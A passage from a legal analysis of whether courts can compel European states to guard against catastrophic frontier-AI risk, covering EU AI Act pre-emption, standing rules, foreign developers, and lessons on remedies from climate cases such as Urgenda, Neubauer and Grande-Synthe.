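A claimant might reply that a state shares responsibility for a dangerous product it allows. The German Constitutional Court accepted a version of this argument in its 1979 Mülheim-Kärlich decision, which held that the state shares responsibility for the dangers of nuclear plants it licenses. But Germany does not license frontier models, so the claimant could use this argument only after the state had introduced the kind of control the claimant wants.

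The Slovak ruling is more useful for deciding what good supervision looks like. The court required independent checks before and after use, and a power to stop a system, which is close to what campaigners want for frontier AI. A claimant could cite these requirements to show that a constitutional court considers such measures workable. They would also slightly strengthen the argument that independent testing is a common standard, although the court was writing about officials who use algorithms to assess citizens.

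To extend that standard to private developers, the claimant still has to establish a positive obligation. The German duty to protect computer systems from third-party attacks is a better basis for that obligation than any of the five algorithm cases.

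## EU law and foreign developers as limits on national suits

A claimant can prove that frontier AI is dangerous and that the state must protect people from it, and still lose because the state cannot do what the claimant asks. The EU has already regulated frontier models and leaves its member states little room to make their own rules. Most developers of these models are also outside Europe, where a European government has no authority.

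### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in all 27 member states without any national statute. Its strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that includes frontier models. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeds that threshold.

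The developer of such a model must evaluate its systemic risks, act to reduce them and report serious incidents. It does not need a permit, and only the voluntary code of practice provides for outside evaluators, so the specimen claim demands more than the Act requires.

The Act also has gaps. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model used to design proteins, seems to fall outside the category, so its developer has no duty under the Act to restrict access to it. The article attributes this to ambiguous wording in the Act and a narrow interpretation in the Commission's guidelines. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that the Act is also weak because it regulates models, while more and more of the risk may come from agents and other systems built around them.

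The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year nobody could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents, examine a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A Commission implementing regulation covers how developers must give access to their models, which can include the source code. It also covers the choice of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

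Article 88 of the Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A Dutch court therefore cannot order a Dutch regulator to investigate OpenAI under those rules.

The Commission's AI Office has few staff for this work. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it has 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Commission is also under pressure from Washington. After it announced an 890 million euro fine against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

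### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shifted more enforcement power from member states to the EU. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against providers of AI systems built on their own general-purpose models, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities keep responsibility for some areas, including AI used to run critical infrastructure.

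A national authority that suspects a violation in one of the AI Office's areas can ask the office to look into it. The office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the office's decisions.

The amendments also postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but not the duties for frontier models. The rules for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. One stated reason for the delay is that member states were late in setting up their own authorities, which a claimant could cite as evidence of neglect.

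A smaller change weakens the code of practice, which is the best standard for the specimen claim. The Commission can no longer approve the code through an implementing act, and the amending regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### Can a member state be stricter?

Climate claimants hardly faced this problem. Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets member states adopt stricter environmental measures than the EU's. The EU's target of a 20 percent cut in emissions was therefore only a minimum, so the Dutch courts could order a 25 percent cut without violating EU law.

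The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the same treaty, which allows the EU to create a single market by replacing differing national rules with common ones. This harmonisation can bar member states from adding stricter rules. Prighter's *AI Act* quotes a recital that refers to "uniform obligations for operators". If the Netherlands required its own test, a model that met every EU rule could be legal in Belgium but illegal in the Netherlands, which is what the Act is meant to prevent.

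*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the Act's main effect is probably to displace national rules. The Act covers nearly all AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them. On this view, a state often cannot regulate even where the EU has chosen not to. If a claimant finds a gap in the Act, the national parliament may therefore not be allowed to fill it.

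*The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the Act's legal basis, arguing that the EU now uses Article 114 to build a market that protects fundamental rights, and no longer merely to make trade easier. A claimant could use this to argue for interpreting the Act's duties generously. The argument does not support extra national duties, because the protection is also meant to be uniform.

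Article 114 has narrow exceptions. A state may keep a stricter rule it already had, for reasons that include protecting human life. To introduce a new one, it must have new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and it must face a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the EU acted. The Commission must then approve the rule.

Upper Austria failed this test when it tried to ban genetically modified crops. The Commission refused permission in 2003, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007 because Upper Austria had not shown that its problem was specific to the region. In 2008, the court annulled the Commission's refusal of a stricter Dutch limit on diesel soot because the Commission had not properly examined the Dutch data. But soot is an environmental problem, and the Netherlands could at least argue that its air was unusually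 bad, whereas an AI-aided pandemic would threaten every member state.

A claimant can best avoid the harmonisation problem by seeking a national law on something the Act does not cover. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. A national law on models that companies use only internally might therefore be lawful, although developers would argue that the EU deliberately left this activity unregulated. Such a law would cover the kind of model involved in the July 2026 incident, but only if a developer ran it in the country that passed the law.

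As worded, the specimen claim would probably fail because a Dutch court cannot order the state to break EU law, and a ban on selling unassessed models would very likely break it.

### Which fundamental rights a German court applies

In Germany, EU law also affects which rights a complainant can invoke. This rule comes from two orders of 6 November 2019 about old reports on the internet.

In *Right to be forgotten I* (2019), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court heard a complaint from a man convicted of murder in 1982. He objected that anyone who searched for his name would find old articles about the crime in the online archive of the magazine Der Spiegel. EU data protection law let member states decide how to balance privacy against press freedom. The court therefore applied the Basic Law, presuming that German rights also provide the protection required by the EU's Charter of Fundamental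 Rights.

In Right to be forgotten II, a company director wanted Google to stop linking her name to a television report about unfair treatment of employees. EU law left no such choice in this case. Marsch (2020) explains in *Kontrafakturen und Cover-Versionen aus Karlsruhe* that the Charter then completely displaces the Basic Law's rights, apart from a few reserve powers. The court also began to apply the Charter itself, which it had previously refused to do.

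The Federal Constitutional Court put Neubauer on the safe side of this line (paragraph 141), even though the Climate Act helped carry out an EU regulation on national emissions. A German statute that only helped the Commission supervise frontier models would probably fall on the other side.

A complainant who has to rely on the Charter still has a right to life, which must protect her at least as well as the European Convention on Human Rights does. But she loses the arguments that come from Germany's Basic Law, including Neubauer's guarantee of future freedom and the rule that a catastrophe must be practically impossible. She would have to persuade judges to find similar protection in the Charter. They also could not declare the AI Act invalid, because only the Court of Justice can do that.

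A German complainant therefore benefits from choosing a subject that the EU has left to the member states, because parliament is free to act on it and the court will apply the Basic Law when it judges parliament's failure to act.

### What a government can still do

Even under the AI Act, member states keep a good deal of power over how well they protect people:

- **Requests to the Commission.** Article 88 lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority needs this for its own work. A court could order the authority to consider such a request and give reasons if it decides against one.
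- **Testing without a ban.** The Netherlands could set up an institute that tests models already on sale and warns hospitals and power companies about what it finds. This would put no condition on selling a model, so it would be much easier to defend under EU law.
- **Protection of essential services.** The main EU law on cybersecurity sets only minimum standards for hospitals, water companies and electricity grids. A state may require more.
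- **Security and defence.** The AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. National courts usually give governments wide discretion here.
- **Public money.** A ministry can refuse to buy an untested model, and a research council can attach safety conditions to its grants, as long as they follow EU rules on procurement and subsidies.
- **Votes in the Council.** National ministers adopt EU laws together with the European Parliament. A court might require a minister to explain a vote, but would hardly dictate one, since the minister has to bargain with 26 other governments.

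The foundation could rewrite its claim around these powers and ask the Hague court to order the state to have a working system by 2029 for testing the models Dutch people use and reporting serious concerns to the Commission. This would avoid the conflict with EU law and make it harder for the state to argue that the EU is responsible, but it would not keep a dangerous model off the market.

The state could still try that answer under the Convention. In Bosphorus (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state is presumed to respect human rights when it merely carries out its EU obligations, unless the protection of those rights is manifestly deficient. The presumption does not cover decisions that EU law leaves to the state. It would therefore protect the Netherlands against a claim over its failure to ban a model, but not over its failure to test models or prepare its hospitals.

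### The EU's own courts

If the EU holds most of the power over frontier models, it seems natural to sue the EU. Ten families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji and a Sami youth association sued it over climate change in 2018, in a case known as Carvalho. They argued that the EU's target of a 40 percent cut in emissions by 2030 violated their fundamental rights, and they wanted a cut of at least 50 to 60 percent.

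The Court of Justice rejected the families' appeal on 25 March 2021, one day after the German judges decided Neubauer. Under a test from 1963, a person can challenge EU legislation of this kind only if it affects them because of some quality that distinguishes them from everyone else. The families argued that climate change affects each person differently. The court held this insufficient, since otherwise almost anyone could challenge a general law.

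The result is hard to defend in principle, because the more people a law endangers, the less likely any of them can sue. But it is settled law, and it would defeat an AI claim even more easily, because the families could at least describe droughts and floods on their own land, whereas someone who fears an AI catastrophe shares that danger with everybody.

An action for failure to act would not avoid the problem. A claimant must first call on the EU institution to act, wait two months and then sue within the next two. Individuals can challenge only the failure to take a decision that would have been addressed to them or would have affected them in a similarly individual way, and a general law on AI would do neither. The claimant might instead challenge the Commission's failure to investigate a developer, but the Commission has wide discretion over which investigations to open.

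The more practical route is a preliminary reference, in which a national court asks the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law or whether an EU act is valid. The claimant has to meet only the national court's standing rules, not the 1963 test. The Dutch foundation could ask the Hague court to refer the question of whether the AI Act forbids a national testing rule. A clear answer would be useful even if the foundation lost, because every government in the EU would then know whether it may adopt such a rule. The reference would probably take well over a year.

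The foundation could also argue that the AI Act is invalid because it protects life too weakly. That would be risky. If the Court of Justice agreed, frontier developers' current duties could disappear, unless the court kept the Act in force until the EU replaced it. The court is also unlikely to agree, because it usually corrects the EU legislature's technical judgments only when they are manifestly wrong.

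### The share of a state that hosts no frontier developer

In Urgenda, the Netherlands had to do "its part" because greenhouse gases came from its own territory. A state with no frontier AI developer could argue that, by this measure, it has no part to do.

The claimant needs a different measure, and the most plausible one is the state's ability to influence the danger. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Klimaatzaak Urgenda* (2019) provides some support, since its summary refers to countries' "specific responsibilities and options". But the court was dividing responsibility for a danger that every country was causing, and a duty based only on influence would be new.

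Another argument comes from Neubauer, where the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that a state that depends on others to solve a problem must not give them an incentive to undermine cooperation, and that its own efforts should strengthen their trust (203). This argument works poorly for a country without frontier developers. Germany gives up something valuable when it cuts emissions, so other countries can see that it is serious. A country that restricts only foreign companies gives up much less, and the US government may see the rules as protectionism.

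What the state could actually do depends on the lever.

Control over market access is the strongest means of influencing foreign developers, but it belongs mostly to the EU. The AI Act applies to developers outside the EU that put general-purpose models on its market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) finds that the Act's influence abroad fits a model in which regulators experiment and learn from one another better than it fits the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the EU market is so large. A claimant should therefore not tell a court that a European rule will automatically change what Californian companies build.

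**Data centres** need land, electricity and permits, all of which national and local authorities control. The Netherlands already limits where companies can build the largest ones. But a developer that cannot build in Groningen can rent computers in Norway or Texas. If the state made a building permit depend on tests of the AI models the data centre would run, the developer could also object that this condition was in effect a national AI law.

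Even **domestic developers** are largely outside a state's direct control. France's Mistral signed the EU code of practice, and the Commission supervises its general-purpose models just as it supervises OpenAI's. France can therefore influence the company mainly as a customer and a source of funding. The Netherlands has a more distant link through the chip-machine maker ASML, which bought about 11 percent of Mistral in 2025. But ASML is a private company, and the Dutch state cannot tell it how to vote its shares.

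Export licences for ASML's machines are the most important means of influencing AI development outside Europe. EU law lets a member state require national export licences for reasons of public security, and since 2023 the Netherlands has required them for some ASML machines that previously needed none. But ASML sells its machines to chip manufacturers in places such as Taiwan and South Korea, not to AI developers. To slow an American developer, the Netherlands would have to restrict sales to those manufacturers, which would also affect phones, cars and hospital equipment.

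Dutch courts review export decisions. In February 2024 an appeal court ordered the state to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. In October 2025 the Supreme Court held that the minister had to reassess the licence within six weeks, but it left the new decision to the minister and kept the exports blocked in the meantime. The case depended on rules that forbid arms exports when there is a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. No comparable rule links chipmaking machines to catastrophic AI risk, so a court could at most ask whether the minister had considered that risk.

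### Victims abroad and dangers from abroad

German courts have considered the limits of a state's reach mainly in cases about victims abroad. In Neubauer, complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal argued that Germany had to protect them too. The Federal Constitutional Court found this conceivable, partly because German emissions contribute to the harm they face, but did not decide the question (174, 175). Any such duty would be weaker than the one owed to people in Germany. The German state cannot build dykes or strengthen houses in Bangladesh, so a court could not judge whether its measures as a whole fell significantly short (178, 181).

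In July 2025 the court's other senate ruled on American drone strikes. The United States relays signals to its drones through its air base at Ramstein in Germany. Two Yemenis who had lost relatives in a 2012 strike wanted Germany to do more to make sure that such strikes complied with international law. The judges accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that international law will be systematically violated. The complaint failed on the second condition, and the judges stressed the government's wide discretion in foreign and security policy.

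A data centre in Frankfurt used to train a dangerous model would resemble the relay station at Ramstein, because in both cases someone uses German territory to create a danger elsewhere. But a company does not violate international law merely by taking reckless risks, so people abroad would struggle to meet the second condition.

An AI claimant who lives in Germany is in a better position than either group. Only the source of the danger is abroad, so she does not have to prove that the state's duty extends beyond the border. The government could still argue that it has few means of controlling a company in California. That is a fair defence against a demand to prevent the danger at its source, but not against a claim that it left hospitals poorly protected, because the state has the means it needs to prepare its own country.

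### Could a court order work towards an AI treaty?

A European state cannot control foreign developers alone, so its most useful step might be to seek an agreement with the states that can. In Neubauer, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must work on climate change internationally, "for example through negotiations, via treaties or in organisations" (149, 201).

Most of that reasoning concerns Article 20a of the Basic Law, which does not cover AI. Article 20a also obliges Germany to act at home when no agreement exists (paragraph 201), and to seek stricter agreements if the Paris target proves inadequate (paragraph 212). But the court derives the basic duty to work internationally from the right to life (paragraph 149). A claimant in an AI case can therefore argue that when a threat to life is too large for one country to address alone, the government must at least raise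 it with other countries.

Such a duty is hard to enforce. In 1980 the court rejected a complaint by Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, who wanted the government to press harder for his release from an Allied prison in Berlin. The judges accepted that Germany had to protect its citizens against foreign states, but let the government decide how.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, asked a US federal court to order the government to begin talks on nuclear disarmament. The United States had promised in a treaty to pursue such talks, but an appeal court rejected the case in 2017, partly because it considered the matter one for the political branches. An AI claimant would have no such treaty promise to rely on.

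Under EU law, when the EU has adopted common rules, only the EU may conclude international agreements that could affect them, which is why the Commission negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention on the EU's behalf. The Netherlands or Germany probably could not, on its own, sign a treaty on testing frontier models. Its government would have to persuade the other member states to give the Commission a mandate, so a court order would have to concern what ministers propose in Brussels.

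A claimant could still ask for a declaration that the government must make serious efforts towards an agreement, and for a published account of what it has done so far. A court could check compliance without choosing a negotiating position. The government would meet the requirement fairly easily, because European states have taken part in AI summits since 2023 and could point to the Council of Europe convention. The claim would have a real chance only against a government that had withdrawn from such talks or could not explain what it wanted from them.

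## What a court can order and whether governments comply

A claimant who proves that the state has broken the law must still ask the court for a remedy. Courts in climate cases have granted remedies ranging from declarations alone to orders that they supervised for years, and the stronger remedies have not always achieved more.

### Declarations

A declaration says that the government has broken the law and relies on the government to put things right.

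A declaration alone did not secure compliance in Belgium. In June 2021 a Brussels court declared that Belgian climate policy violated the European Convention on Human Rights, but it refused to set an emissions target. The Brussels Court of Appeal reviewed what the authorities had done since, and in November 2023 it found that the federal government, Flanders and the Brussels region were still violating the Convention (Lavrysen, De Sadeleer and Schoukens 2026, *Instruments of Climate Mitigation and Energy Transition*).

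The Strasbourg judgment in KlimaSeniorinnen also left Switzerland to choose its own remedy. The Swiss parliament sharply criticised the judgment and later maintained that Swiss law already complied. In March 2025 the Council of Europe, which monitors compliance with Strasbourg judgments, refused to close the case and told Switzerland to present a plan, Bookman and colleagues report.

A declaration can still be a useful first step. In France's Affaire du Siècle ("case of the century"), four associations sued the state over its climate policy. According to the Paris Administrative Court's *The Case of the Century*, the court held the state responsible in February 2021 for failing to fully meet its goals for cutting emissions. It awarded each association one euro, kept the case open and issued a much stronger order eight months later.

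### Orders to explain or think again

A court can also tell the government to justify its policy. Grande-Synthe, a low-lying coastal town near Dunkirk, had asked the French government to do more to cut emissions and received no answer. In November 2020 the Conseil d'État gave the government three months to show that it could meet its 2030 target, as the research institute IDDRI noted. The government's explanation did not convince the judges, and in July 2021 they annulled its refusal to do more and ordered it to take "all useful measures" by 31 March 2022.

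Ireland's Supreme Court quashed the national climate plan in 2020 because it was too vague to satisfy the country's climate act. The government rewrote its plan within nine months, according to Bookman and colleagues.

Both courts could compare the government's policy with a duty parliament had written into law. A judge who asked a government to justify its AI policy would usually have no such duty to compare it with, and would have to decide whether the government's reasoning is coherent.

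### Deadlines for parliament

In Neubauer, the Federal Constitutional Court left the Climate Act in force and gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to regulate the years after 2030. Parliament needed only three months. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, a case summary by an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, lists what it changed on 24 June 2021:

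- The target for 2030 rose from 55 to 65 percent below 1990 levels.
- A new target for 2040 required a cut of 88 percent.
- The date for climate neutrality moved from 2050 to 2045.

After Neubauer, Germany adopted a higher 2030 target for cutting emissions and an earlier date for climate neutrality, though the court had ordered neither. A federal election was then three months away, and the EU had already agreed to raise its own 2030 target from 40 to 55 percent. Germany would therefore probably have tightened its law without the ruling, but more slowly.

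In 2024 the German parliament kept the targets in the Federal Climate Change Act but weakened the consequences of missing them. Before, if a sector such as transport exceeded its annual limit, the responsible ministry had to propose corrective measures within three months. Now the government has to act only if forecasts in two consecutive years show that total emissions up to 2030 will be too high, and it can make up for one sector's failure in another. Luisa Neubauer and others who won in 2021 have challenged the change.

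It is less clear whether the amendment also disregards the 2021 order. Bodle and Sina (2021) explain in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* that the court wanted parliament to define emission levels early and transparently enough for people to plan. The court did not prescribe how the state must enforce those levels.

A deadline also puts less pressure on parliament when the law at issue protects people. Hesse's police would have lost their data analysis powers if the state parliament had missed the court's 2023 deadline. But if the Climate Act had lapsed, the complainants would have been worse off. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore relied mostly on parliament's respect for its rulings, as did South Korea's court when it set a similar deadline.

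The Bonaire order in the Netherlands goes somewhat further by requiring the state to put binding targets into law. The existing Dutch Climate Act requires ministers only to "strive" for a 55 percent cut by 2030. Nieuws.nl reported in November 2026 that the state's lawyer also said the EU's 55 percent target only obliges a single member state to make an effort, while Greenpeace considers it enforceable. A claimant who asks for legislation should therefore ask that it contain duties a court can enforce.

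### What happened to the 25 percent

The courts in Urgenda ordered the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The state narrowly complied. Emissions fell from 220.5 million tonnes in 1990 to 164.3 million in 2020, a cut of 25.5 percent.

The government took several measures because of the rulings. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* reports that the government closed the Hemweg coal plant in December 2019 instead of 2024 and raised a green energy subsidy for 2020 from 2 to 4 billion euros. Parliament extended a waste tax to imported waste. In July 2021, after the deadline, it limited coal plants to 35 percent of their earlier carbon dioxide emissions for 2022 to 2024.

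These measures explain little of the fall in emissions, according to Mayer (2023), in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*. He estimates that they cut Dutch emissions in 2020 by only about 1.3 million tonnes. That small amount may still have decided whether the state complied:

Emissions allowed in 2020: 220.5 × 0.75 ≈ 165.4 million tonnes

Actual emissions: 164.3 million tonnes

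Emissions without the measures: 164.3 + 1.3 = 165.6 million tonnes

On these figures, the state would have missed the target by about 0.2 million tonnes if it had ignored the courts. But the official inventory could be off by about 4.4 million tonnes either way. Mayer estimates a 69 percent probability that the Netherlands really reached 25 percent.

The pandemic reduced economic activity, and a fairly warm year reduced demand for heating. The pandemic's share of the fall in emissions is uncertain, but if it lowered them by even 1 percent, the state would have missed its 25 percent target without the pandemic. Emissions rose again after the lockdowns, and for a time the cut was below the target.

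Mayer also claims that the ruling slightly increased global emissions, by 0.3 million tonnes between 2020 and 2029. The waste tax, for example, led British companies to bury waste that Dutch plants would have burned, and landfills release greenhouse gases for years. Closing a power plant in one country can also move its emissions to another. Mayer concedes that such estimates are very uncertain. They also capture the effects of particular measures better than political effects. International IDEA thinks the case increased pressure to carry out the Dutch Climate Act and a national climate agreement, both already under way. The government seems to have formally complied with the order, which made a small measurable difference by its deadline, but the longer-term effect is disputed.

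### Numbers in France and Belgium

In October 2021 the Paris court ruled again in Affaire du Siècle. France had exceeded its emissions budget for 2015 to 2018 by 62 million tonnes. The court subtracted the fall in emissions in 2020, although that was mainly due to the pandemic, and ordered the government to make up the remaining 15 million tonnes by the end of 2022.

At that date the state was still 3 to 5 million tonnes short of the required cuts. But emissions in the first quarter of 2023 were 5 million tonnes lower than a year earlier, and in December 2023 the court found that this closed the gap. Linklaters' *Paris court rejects NGOs' request to order the French state to take* explains that the court counted reductions caused by the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The associations appealed. In December 2024 the Conseil d'État (2024) sent their appeal to the Paris administrative court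 of appeal, which it considered the proper court.

In November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal set a higher target than either of these courts. It ordered the federal government, Flanders and the Brussels region to do their part in cutting Belgian emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and left them to agree with Wallonia on how to divide the cuts.

The Belgian authorities have not done what the court ordered. The Flemish environment minister called the ruling judicial activism, according to *Climate Litigation, Separation of Powers and Federalism à la Belge*, and Flanders appealed to Belgium's highest court in April 2024. The four governments agreed on a national climate plan in October 2025. Lavrysen and colleagues describe the plan as far below the court's target, and they expected the highest court to rule in autumn 2026. In September 2026 the claimants launched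 a campaign, Klimaatzaak's *ALL RISE. Van arrest naar actie* ("from judgment to action"), because the authorities were not carrying out the 2023 judgment.

Belgium's division of power probably makes this worse, because each government can say that the others should do more, and the order does not set each one's share. An AI order addressed to "the state" could have the same problem in a federal country, or where several ministries share responsibility.

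### Penalties and supervision

Claimants often ask for penalty payments to make a government obey, but courts in climate cases have mostly not imposed them. The Paris court refused a penalty of 1.1 billion euros in Affaire du Siècle. The Brussels court postponed its decision on a penalty of a million euros a month until it had emissions figures for 2022 to 2024, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium, Flanders and Brussels condemned for inadequate climate policy*.

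A financial penalty against a state is also odd, because taxpayers pay it and the money may go to another part of the state. In the Grande-Synthe case, the associations asked for 75 million euros for every six months of delay, to be divided among five public bodies, including the national housing agency. The Conseil d'État did impose such penalties over air pollution, though the embarrassment probably mattered more than the money. It ordered the state to pay 10 million euros in 2021 and 20 million in 2022, most of it to public bodies.

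A court has more influence when it supervises its order, because the government has to keep reporting to it. The Conseil d'État supervised its Grande-Synthe order for four years. In May 2023 it found no credible guarantee that France would meet its target, ordered further measures by 30 June 2024 and demanded evidence of their effects. The court's staff then questioned the ministry in writing. In July 2025 the judges held a hearing with the parties and the High Council on Climate, an independent advisory body.

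The Conseil d'État's *Municipality of Grande-Synthe and others* (2025) describes how a judge should check compliance (paragraph 9). The judge looks at whether the state has met its interim targets, what measures it has taken or announced, including any that might raise emissions, and what effects experts expect. The judge then decides whether the target is "reasonably attainable", with a sufficient margin for error.

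On 24 October 2025 the judges decided that the French government was complying, and closed the case. French emissions had averaged 406 million tonnes a year from 2019 to 2023, below the budget of 425 million. The estimate for 2025 was only 4 million tonnes below that year's limit. The government's forecast for 2030 showed a cut of 39.5 percent instead of the required 40, but it left out measures adopted after 2023.

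The judges measured France against the targets in force in July 2021, a weakness that would matter a great deal for AI. In 2023 the EU raised France's required emissions cut in sectors such as transport and buildings from 37 to 47.5 percent below 2005 levels, and the court did not examine whether France would meet the new target. A claim by Notre Affaire à Tous (2025), one of the associations in the case, now raises the newer EU duties. If a court had supervised an AI order for the same four years and applied the standards of 2021, it would have tested whether the government's precautions were adequate for models older than ChatGPT.

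Some courts supervise more closely still. A Pakistani court, for instance, appointed a commission to see that the government carried out its climate policy.

### Why courts leave the means open

Nearly all these courts told the government what to achieve and let it decide how. The Paris court said choosing the measures was outside its power. The Brussels Court of Appeal believed it could require only the minimum on which scientists and governments agreed, and could not prescribe particular rules. Dutch courts may not order legislation with particular content.

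Courts leave the choice of measures to governments partly for democratic reasons. A country can cut a million tonnes of emissions by closing a power plant or by making petrol more expensive, and each option burdens different people. Voters can hold a government, unlike a judge, accountable for that choice. The practical reason is that a court hears two sides argue about one problem, whereas a ministry has to fit its measures together with everything else it does.

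Mayer's criticism points to a drawback of this approach, which is that a government under pressure to reach a number will look for whatever changes the number quickly. The Dutch waste tax lowered the emissions counted in the Dutch inventory, even if it did not lower global emissions. Mayer concludes that judges should leave targets to politicians. A less drastic answer is to give governments longer deadlines and ask them to explain how their measures work.

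Courts sometimes order a specific measure instead of leaving the choice to the government. In October 2025 a Brussels court halted building and paving on plots larger than half a hectare until the region revises its land-use plan, or until the end of 2026 at the latest. The region has appealed. A claimant in an AI case might want a similar freeze on new models until the state adopts safety rules. But the Brussels region already controls building in its territory, while European states issue no permits for frontier models, so a court would have to create the ban itself.

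### Four draft orders for frontier AI

A good order is clear about what the state must do, and the claimant can measure whether the state has done it. It also respects the legislature's choices and lets the state prove compliance without a second trial about the science. Some AI orders would meet these tests better than others.

**A national risk assessment**

> Within nine months, the state shall publish an assessment of how frontier AI could cause mass deaths or disable essential services in this country. For cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, it shall set out the evidence, its current measures and why it considers them sufficient. It shall update the assessment every year.

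This order does well on every test. It lists what the document must contain, and anyone can check whether the document exists. The government can usually write the document without a new law, and remains free to conclude that the risk is small if it gives reasons. The annual update avoids the French problem of judging an old policy by old standards. The state would need to keep some details secret, such as which hospital networks are easiest to attack, but could show them to the judges alone.

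The order's weakness is that a careless assessment also counts as an assessment, at least at first.

**A framework by a certain date**

> By 31 December 2028, parliament shall decide by statute which authority monitors the risks frontier AI poses to people in this country, how often it reports, and how the state must respond to a serious finding.

An order to pass a statute by a set date resembles the order in Neubauer. Compliance is easy to check because the date is clear and a statute is easy to find. Parliament can choose a strict or lenient law, but it must pass one. The order also avoids a conflict with EU law if the statute concerns national preparation rather than conditions for selling a model.

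A court would find it harder to decide whether the statute is good enough. A parliament could create an understaffed authority, or comply now and loosen the law in a few years, as Germany did. British courts cannot order Parliament to legislate.

**Independent testing before release**

> From 1 January 2029, the state shall ensure that no company offers a frontier model in this country before independent experts have assessed it for catastrophic risk.

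The specimen claim seeks an order that the government require independent experts to assess each frontier model. Because only a few companies make such models, a public register could show whether each one had been assessed. But the court would have to define "frontier" and "independent", and a threshold based on computation would soon be out of date. The register could also be complete while the testing was poor, if developers paid the experts and chose what they saw.

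An order to keep untested models off the market also interferes more with the legislature than an order to cut emissions. A state can cut emissions in many ways, but it can hardly keep untested models off the market without a law that forbids selling them. The order therefore comes close to prescribing a particular law, and in most European countries that law would probably also conflict with the AI Act. A court could more safely order the state to test models that people already use and to publish how many it has tested.

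**A limit on catastrophic risk**

> The state shall keep the yearly probability that frontier AI kills more than 10,000 people in this country below 1 in 10,000.

As written, this order is the most similar of the four to the one in Urgenda, because it sets a result and leaves the means entirely open. A judge who read only the order might also find it the clearest.

A court order limiting the probability of harm from AI fails because nobody can measure that probability. Mayer points out that none of the three Urgenda judgments explained how to count Dutch emissions. This caused little trouble because UN rules already specified how countries should count them, and outside experts reviewed the results. AI risk has no agreed method of measurement, so a court would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

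Waiting to see what happens would not help much either. Suppose the true yearly risk is 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit. The chance that thirty years pass without a catastrophe is still:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74 percent

If the risk is exactly at the limit, the chance of thirty years without a catastrophe is 99.7 percent. Thirty such years are therefore nearly as likely under a government that is failing badly as under one that complies. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the government, but that evidence would come much too late to prevent the harm.

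The order would also take a political decision away from parliament, since the court would have to decide how much risk of mass death is acceptable in return for the benefits of AI. Unlike the judges in Urgenda, it could not rely on a figure that governments had endorsed.

### Would the state only produce paperwork?

Courts can most easily check compliance with procedural orders, such as orders to publish a document, set up an authority or carry out a test. One objection is that the state will do only what such an order requires. A ministry could comply by paying consultants for a long report that finds present policy adequate, which would leave people in Europe no safer from a dangerous model. The order could even do harm, because a government that has complied can tell its critics that the matter is closed.

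This objection is serious, and the climate cases partly support it. Germany's 2021 targets looked impressive, but critics said the law lacked a workable way to meet them. Numerical orders can also have this weakness. France achieved part of its required 15-million-tonne reduction because of the pandemic, and the Netherlands lowered its recorded emissions by turning away foreign waste.

A court can make it harder for a government to comply only on paper. It can require reasons and reject bad ones, as the Conseil d'État did twice before it closed the Grande-Synthe case. It can also seek comment from outside the government. In Grande-Synthe, the judges relied on the work of the High Council on Climate, which had the data and the standing to contradict ministers. Most countries have no comparable body for frontier AI, so an order for a risk assessment should also require an independent review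 of it. Otherwise, the court would have only the claimant's experts to weigh against the ministry's.

A published assessment also limits what the government can say later. The Dutch state lost Urgenda partly because its own minister had told parliament in 2009 what a credible target would be. If a government writes that AI-aided attacks could shut down its hospitals, it will have trouble explaining two years later why it has done nothing. So an assessment obtained through a first lawsuit could supply the evidence for a second, more demanding one.

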